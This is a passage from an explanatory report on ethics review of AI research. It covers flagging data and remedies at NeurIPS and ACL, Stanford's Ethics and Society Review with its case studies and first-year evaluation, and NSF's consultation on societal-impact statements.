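In 2021, some technical reviewers flagged papers because they disliked them, for instance because the authors had presented the results badly. Others flagged plagiarism, which the organizers had mistakenly listed on the form as an ethical issue even though the program chairs were supposed to handle it.

The following year, 115 of the 419 flagged main-track papers had no category attached to the flag. The ethics chairs checked these 115 by hand and found no apparent issue in 103. The main-track total may be higher, because this count covers only the papers they had to check by hand. In the data track, 50 of the 81 flagged papers had no apparent issue. Reviewers complained that they did not know what the flag was for, and the form had no space for them to explain why they had used it.

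Nobody knows how many papers reviewers should have flagged but didn't. Late in the 2021 process, the program chairs searched the submissions for the names of withdrawn datasets and for work on surveillance or on generating faces and voices. They found papers with ethical problems that reviewers had not flagged. The 2022 chairs ran a similar search that included the term "facial recognition", so it would have found the paper on family albums even if no reviewer had raised the issue. A search like this finds only harms that the organizers already know to look for, so it would miss new kinds of risk, where an outside expert could help most.

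NeurIPS has tried several other remedies. It published a list of withdrawn datasets in 2022 and has required reviewers to name an area of concern since 2023. Its 2026 guidelines for the data track, now called Evaluations and Datasets, ask reviewers to flag a paper only if it appears to raise an issue under the Code and they do not feel able to judge the issue's severity or suggest a remedy (NeurIPS, 2026). A dataset for testing child-safety filters may need an expert if the dataset lacks proper access controls. A collection of news articles containing racist material does not need one if the reviewer can explain to the authors how to fix the problem. The test should reduce unnecessary flags, but it may also lead overconfident reviewers to handle problems they don't understand. The 2021 experiment came before all these changes, so it can't show whether they made flagging more consistent.

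Reviewers flag data papers much more often than other papers. In 2023 they flagged 11 percent of submissions to the data track and 3.2 percent of those to the main track. In 2022 the gap was wider, at 25 and 3.5 percent by the later count. Luccioni and colleagues list problems that datasets raise, including consent, privacy, storing biometric data and copying material from websites. A reviewer can check many of these in the paper itself, and authors intend other people to use the dataset. With a new training algorithm, a reviewer has to imagine an application before finding anything to object to. Of the 31 data papers with confirmed issues in 2022, the ethics chairs judged two minor, 25 serious and four severe. They recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for the severe cases but left the decision to the track's chairs.

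### Sorting flags first

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs leading conferences on language technology, adds a screening step between the flag and the review. According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), its ethics chairs looked through 391 flagged papers and selected 75 for full review. One ethics reviewer and one chair judged each of these together. The chairs also wrote short comments on about ten other papers.

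The ACL chairs report verdicts on 56 papers: one had no issue, 24 had minor issues, 27 had major ones, and the committee recommended rejecting four. The share of papers with no issue was much lower than at NeurIPS in 2021, where both ethics reviewers found no problem in about a third of the papers they shared. Some of that difference comes from ACL's process, in which a chair had already decided that each paper deserved a full review and then helped to judge it.

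ACL's ethics committee did not make the final decision either. Authors there receive reviews before deciding whether to submit their paper to the conference. They submitted seven of the papers with major issues, and the conference accepted three after considering the authors' replies and the senior area chairs' recommendations.

If NeurIPS had selected the same proportion of its 958 flagged papers in 2024, about 184 would have needed full review. Each of its 377 ethics reviewers could have read about one paper, which would have been enough to give every selected paper two reviews. The chairs would have had to sort the papers quickly, though; ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* (2025) sets a target of 48 hours for the first sorting. Sorting the flagged papers also wouldn't have helped to find ethical problems in papers that nobody flagged.

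### "Educational, not prohibitive"

Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2021 that ethics reviews "are meant to be educational, not prohibitive", and later chairs have said much the same. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* says that ethics should "guide, not limit" scientific discovery.

The published outcomes support the second half of the 2021 claim, since the main track rejected only one of the 265 flagged papers on ethical grounds. NeurIPS accepted 16 percent of the flagged papers, compared with 25.6 percent of all submissions. But reviewers sometimes flagged papers because they thought the work was poor, so the flags may not have caused the lower acceptance rate.

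It is harder to tell whether authors learned anything. They responded to 31 percent of the ethics reviews (140 of 452). That probably understates their interest, because nearly half the ethics reviews of papers with two reviewers reported no issue, which left little to answer. Authors also withdrew 29 percent of flagged papers. Bengio and colleagues mention that some authors made significant improvements, but do not say how many.

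Timing is a bigger obstacle because, as Prunkl and colleagues note, the project is finished by the time it is reviewed. Ethics reviewers often asked only for more discussion in the paper, which authors can add in an afternoon. In other cases they recommended new experiments, a different dataset or limits on releasing the code. The 2023 guidelines suggest replacing a harmful application if it is incidental to the paper, and give the extreme example of classifying birds instead of people's ethnicity. The face-recognition group has no such option, and although it could restrict access to its model, it can hardly ask everyone in two million photographs for consent.

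The chairs rejected only one main-track paper over ethical concerns in 2021. They decided that its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the final version was due, though the same advice a year earlier might have changed the project.

Most of these ethics reviews stay private, so other researchers learn little from them. Luccioni and colleagues saw a clear educational benefit in publishing them, but worried about unhelpful public involvement in the review process. Authors also have less reason to agree to publication when the criticism of their paper is more serious.

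## Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The idea for Stanford's ESR came from a rejected grant application. Debra Satz, a philosopher and dean at Stanford, wrote in an email about it that IRBs do not consider risks to human society. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist who had worked on the application, told the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences that her comment "gave words to much of the uncertainty" he had felt in his career.

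Bernstein took the idea to Margaret Levi, a political scientist, and they proposed it to the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds AI research across the university. HAI put them in touch with the bioethicist David Magnus. Betsy Rajala and Quinn Waeiss coordinated the work and, with the four professors, wrote the study of the first year. The pilot began in spring 2020, according to Stanford HAI's *A New Approach to Mitigating AI's Negative Impact*.

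Bernstein and colleagues tied the review to grant funding partly so they could act early, and partly because researchers who never need an IRB's permission still need funding. They also wanted to reach people who would not ask for advice. Checklists and drop-in sessions attract researchers who already care about ethics, whereas everyone who applies to a participating program has to write a statement. But a Stanford researcher who funds the same project with a company's money can skip the ESR.

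### From statement to recommendation

Applicants submit an ESR statement, usually about one page long, with their proposal. In the first year, the statement had two parts. In the first, applicants described the risks to the society their research was aimed at, to groups within that society and to the rest of the world. In the second, they set out principles that researchers in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explained how their own design applied those principles. The founders added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

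In its later instructions, titled *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, the Stanford Ethics and Society Review asks researchers for a risk, a principle and a design commitment in turn, and gives examples of each. The group with the family albums might write that police could use its model to track people, that people should control any system that recognizes them, and that the model will therefore run only on the user's own device. The ESR suggests the same kind of local processing for sensors. At this stage the group has not downloaded two million photographs, so it could still recruit volunteers instead.

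HAI first judges the scientific merit of the proposals and sends the ethics panel only those it wants to fund. At least two panelists read each proposal, including one who knows the general field and one who brings a different perspective. The first panel had about 15 members, from departments including computer science, anthropology and medicine.

Each panelist writes comments and gives the project a score from 1 ("no concern") to 5 ("very concerned"). Applicants never see the scores. The chairs use the scores to pick the most worrying projects for a panel meeting. There, the chairs and panelists decide which applicants must iterate, which means answering the comments before the ESR recommends funding.

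All applicants receive anonymous comments from the panelists. Those who must iterate do so with a chair, so that panelists do not have to argue with colleagues. The panel works over one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, and applicants attach their written replies and any new commitments to the original statement. The ESR can recommend against funding as a last resort, but HAI makes the final decision.

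### The AI tutors and the stress sensor

One of the larger grants went to six professors of computer science, education and psychology who wanted to build AI tutors and test them online and in schools. They wrote that their tools would "force-multiply teachers" and would teach without a human only where no teacher was available. The panelists asked which design features would make the tutors more useful for helping teachers than for replacing them. They also asked whether the data would include students from different backgrounds, and how the team would recruit them.

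Their last question was whether the tutors would learn to neglect the students most likely to drop out, who are often from poorer families. A system rewarded for keeping students engaged over a long period may score best by concentrating on those who would have stayed anyway.

The researchers answered each point:

- **Teachers' jobs.** They cited research that ranked teachers among the workers AI was least likely to displace, and promised to design the tutors on the assumption that a teacher was in the room.
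- **Data.** A team member who specialized in inclusive education for marginalized communities would lead this work, and the team would test whether the tutors worked for diverse groups.
- **Students likely to drop out.** They said that solving this problem was one of the aims of the research, and promised to consult experts in educational equity throughout.

The panel accepted these answers. The promise about teachers is specific enough for someone to check the finished tutor against it. In the answer about dropouts, the team commits to studying the problem. That is reasonable before the research has started, but it gives the panel nothing to enforce if the study finds no solution.

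Researchers in medicine and electrical engineering applied for a smaller grant for a noninvasive device that measures stress at work. They recognized that repressive governments and oppressive employers might use it for surveillance. They offered no principle or design feature to prevent this, and said only that they would take privacy and users' control seriously.

The panelists required the researchers to iterate and to name specific features. One panelist pointed them to earlier work on giving participants their own stress results. After meeting an ESR chair, the researchers wrote a reply about protecting the data they collected, but it did not cover what might happen once a company sold the technology. They eventually promised to explain in every paper from the project how the design protects privacy and why that matters. The ESR judged this proportionate to the risk and recommended funding.

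An employer who buys such a sensor does not have to follow advice in a research paper. The promise could still influence other engineers, and the ESR's later instructions recommend it as one way to deal with dual use. They also list a stronger measure, keeping the data on the user's device, where an employer could not easily collect them.

### What panelists found in the first year

The ESR reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for small seed grants. All six large projects and ten of the seed projects had to iterate, three of those ten more than once. The ESR eventually supported all 41.

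Panelists raised ethical issues that the applicants had not mentioned on 26 of the 35 seed projects. Bernstein and colleagues sorted the issues by theme, and the most common were these:

| Issue | Projects where applicants raised it | Projects where panelists added it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an IRB, such as participants' consent | 14 | 6 |
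| Affected people left out of design or deployment | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

Applicants were thus fairly good at noticing gaps in their data and worse at seeing which groups their finished work might hurt. But the panel let 18 of the 26 projects through without requiring a reply, so most applicants who learned of a new issue were free to ignore it.

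Panelists were better at finding problems than at suggesting solutions, proposing a way to reduce a risk only six times and a possible collaborator only twice. Several researchers wanted more help, and one in medicine said the comments did not show "how big the issues really are". The private score would have given some indication of their seriousness.

### What researchers said about it

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects and received answers from 23 projects. Every respondent was willing to go through the ESR again, though about eight would do so only if required. Fifty-eight percent said the review had influenced the design of their project. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 37 to 77 percent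 for that figure.

Charts in the earlier preprint indicate that the 58 percent was 15 of 26 people, five of whom only "somewhat" agreed. Among respondents who had to iterate, the share was 67 percent, or four of six, and one changed answer would have lowered it to 50 percent. Among the rest it was apparently 55 percent, or 11 of 20. These groups are too small for the survey to show that iterating made a difference.

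The interviews give more detail about what "influenced" meant. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, from 15 projects, four named a concrete change they had made. One engineering team, working on buildings that support well-being, was considering making privacy its main research question after a "pretty strong reaction" from the panel. Another researcher changed how the project involved local experts. Six more expected an effect later because their work had barely begun.

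Five interviewees thought the review had no effect on their design. Another said the panel's comments could have changed the project, but the comments were about data the team had already collected, so even a review at the funding stage came too late.

Writing the statement also led some researchers to consider ethical problems. An engineer described a team spending two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because "we don't want to be embarrassed" in front of the panel. A psychologist learned about possible ethical problems with AI by discussing the statement with a co-applicant. When asked what research ethics meant in their work, only three interviewees mentioned issues beyond those an IRB covers.

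This is good evidence that a short requirement can start such conversations and that the researchers who received grants did not resent it, but much weaker evidence that the ESR made research safer. The researchers reported on themselves, and nobody had measured their attitudes or plans beforehand or compared them with a group that skipped the ESR. A few of the researchers had applied to HAI partly because of the ESR. The survey also left out applicants whom HAI had turned down, although they had written statements too.

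The founders were evaluating their own program. As precautions, they brought in outside researchers to conduct the interviews and withheld the data from a co-author who supervised some participants. But the interviews ended in February 2021, when many projects were just starting, and the study did not check whether researchers did what they had promised. It also did not test whether a different pair of panelists would have raised the same issues.

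### Objections to the ESR

Making funding depend on an ethics panel could threaten academic freedom. Bernstein and colleagues reply that researchers can seek funding elsewhere, but they recognize that this answer would weaken if the practice spread. If every major funder had such a panel, a researcher with an unpopular project would have nowhere else to apply. The founders suggest publishing the principles that panelists apply, although they admit that nobody has settled how much mitigation is enough.

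People may also ask why these professors should decide what is ethical. The founders' answer is to choose respected faculty from across the university. That may satisfy Stanford engineers, but it gives no voice to teachers whose jobs an AI tutor might affect or employees whom a sensor might monitor. Bernstein and colleagues call the absence of community members an obvious limitation.

Other critics might worry that the panel is too weak and merely lets the university look responsible. The ESR approved every project in its first year, which is consistent with that worry but also with applicants fixing their plans when asked. Checking whether researchers kept their commitments would help show which explanation is right. The founders planned to ask for updates in researchers' annual reports to HAI. Stanford HAI's call for proposals, *2026 Seed Grants*, requires recipients to report their findings,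 impact, publications and future plans within 30 days of the project's end, but does not require them to report on their ESR commitments.

One engineer who had iterated found the process "a little … redundant" because it resembled an IRB review at a different stage. In the first year, 14 of the 35 statements did discuss matters that belong to an IRB. The later instructions tell applicants to let the IRB handle risks to participants.

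Researchers were more divided than the survey suggested over whether the panel should be able to reject a project. About 20 of the 26 respondents agreed that it should be able to reject especially problematic proposals, and only one disagreed. In the interviews, five of the 11 supporters wanted the panel to reject a project only after applicants had had a chance to revise it. Some engineers feared that a panel with a veto would turn funding decisions into a combined score for science and social good, or would block research into the dangers that most needed study.

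A medical researcher argued that the ESR should have less authority because, unlike an IRB, it does not get into serious trouble if it approves harmful experiments. The current arrangement partly reflects this view, since HAI's leadership decides any case that the panel and the applicants cannot resolve. But the panel can delay funding, and at least one panelist in the first year wanted to veto several projects. The founders also noticed that panelists tended to act as reviewers when they were supposed to be coaches.

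### The record since the first year

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million, according to a letter from its founders and colleagues that Stanford HAI (2024) published. That is an average of 30 to 40 proposals a year, about the same as at the start. Magnus had said the biggest challenge would be growing to 400 or 4,000 proposals, which the ESR has not yet had to do. The founders estimated that staff could identify about half the proposals as low-risk before professors read them.

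ESR staff code every proposal and the panelists' comments for the risks they mention. Bias came up in 80 percent of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61 percent, worsening inequality in 60 percent, privacy in 45 percent and errors by the tool in 34 percent. These figures reflect the concerns of applicants and panelists, not how many projects went on to cause harm. They also cannot show a trend, because the categories differ from those of the first year.

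The letter also describes a project to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. The researchers read the examples in the ESR's instructions and realized that someone could use their algorithm to find poisons. They promised to publicize its proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panelists thought this was not enough because the tool would be so attractive to malicious users, and they urged the researchers to do more.

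The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They then voluntarily returned to the ESR, which led the ESR to develop a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine. This is the clearest case of the ESR affecting more than one project. The letter does not describe how the researchers finally protected their tool.

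The ESR is still part of HAI's grant process. The 2026 call offered about 25 seed grants of up to $75,000 each, with proposals due on August 18. One of the proposal's three pages had to be an ESR statement, and HAI listed the ESR's recommendation among its selection criteria.

The founders hoped that other universities would copy the process, but none appears to have done so. The Stanford Daily reported in 2023 that researchers were asking the ESR for advice outside the grant process, and that Waeiss had introduced a mock review in a design course. Stanford University (2023) stated that several major technology companies, which it did not name, were using the ESR as a model. A later article, *Vulnerability in research ethics*, urges funders to require ethical reflection and cites the ESR as a success. No evaluation of the ESR seems to have appeared since the founders' study of its first year,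 so outsiders who recommend it still depend on that study.

### The National Science Foundation's consultation

A federal funder could extend this kind of review far beyond one university. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which helped fund the ESR, pays for research in nearly every field. In August 2022 Congress directed it to make applicants address ethical and societal considerations where relevant. The provision, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, gave NSF two years to change its instructions. Applicants could describe foreseeable risks and ways to reduce them, or state that they saw none.

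NSF asked for advice only after the two years had passed. Its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* invited comments until December 13, 2024, on how to add these considerations to merit review, the process by which NSF judges proposals. The ESR's founders and colleagues replied in their November letter. They suggested that NSF ask about harm in the same place where applicants already have to describe how their work could benefit society. They also recommended adding one or two reviewers with suitable expertise to the existing panels.

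This differs from their own practice at Stanford, where the ESR is a separate step after merit review. They argued that adding reviewers might take less time than creating a new process. FASEB, a federation of biological research societies, instead advised NSF to use a uniform process outside merit review, because NSF chooses panel members for their scientific knowledge and they may not be able to judge ethical or security risks. The ESR's first year gives some support to FASEB's concern, because in most projects, panelists chosen partly for their knowledge of ethics and society found issues that the applicants had missed.

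NSF has apparently not introduced the requirement. In June 2026 it released a draft replacement for its guide for applicants and took comments until August 24. The University of Michigan's *NSF releases request for information* (2026) lists the main changes, which include new rules on publishing data and on dangerous research with infectious agents and toxins, but no requirement for a general statement on societal harm. The list is not exhaustive, and NSF could still add the requirement.
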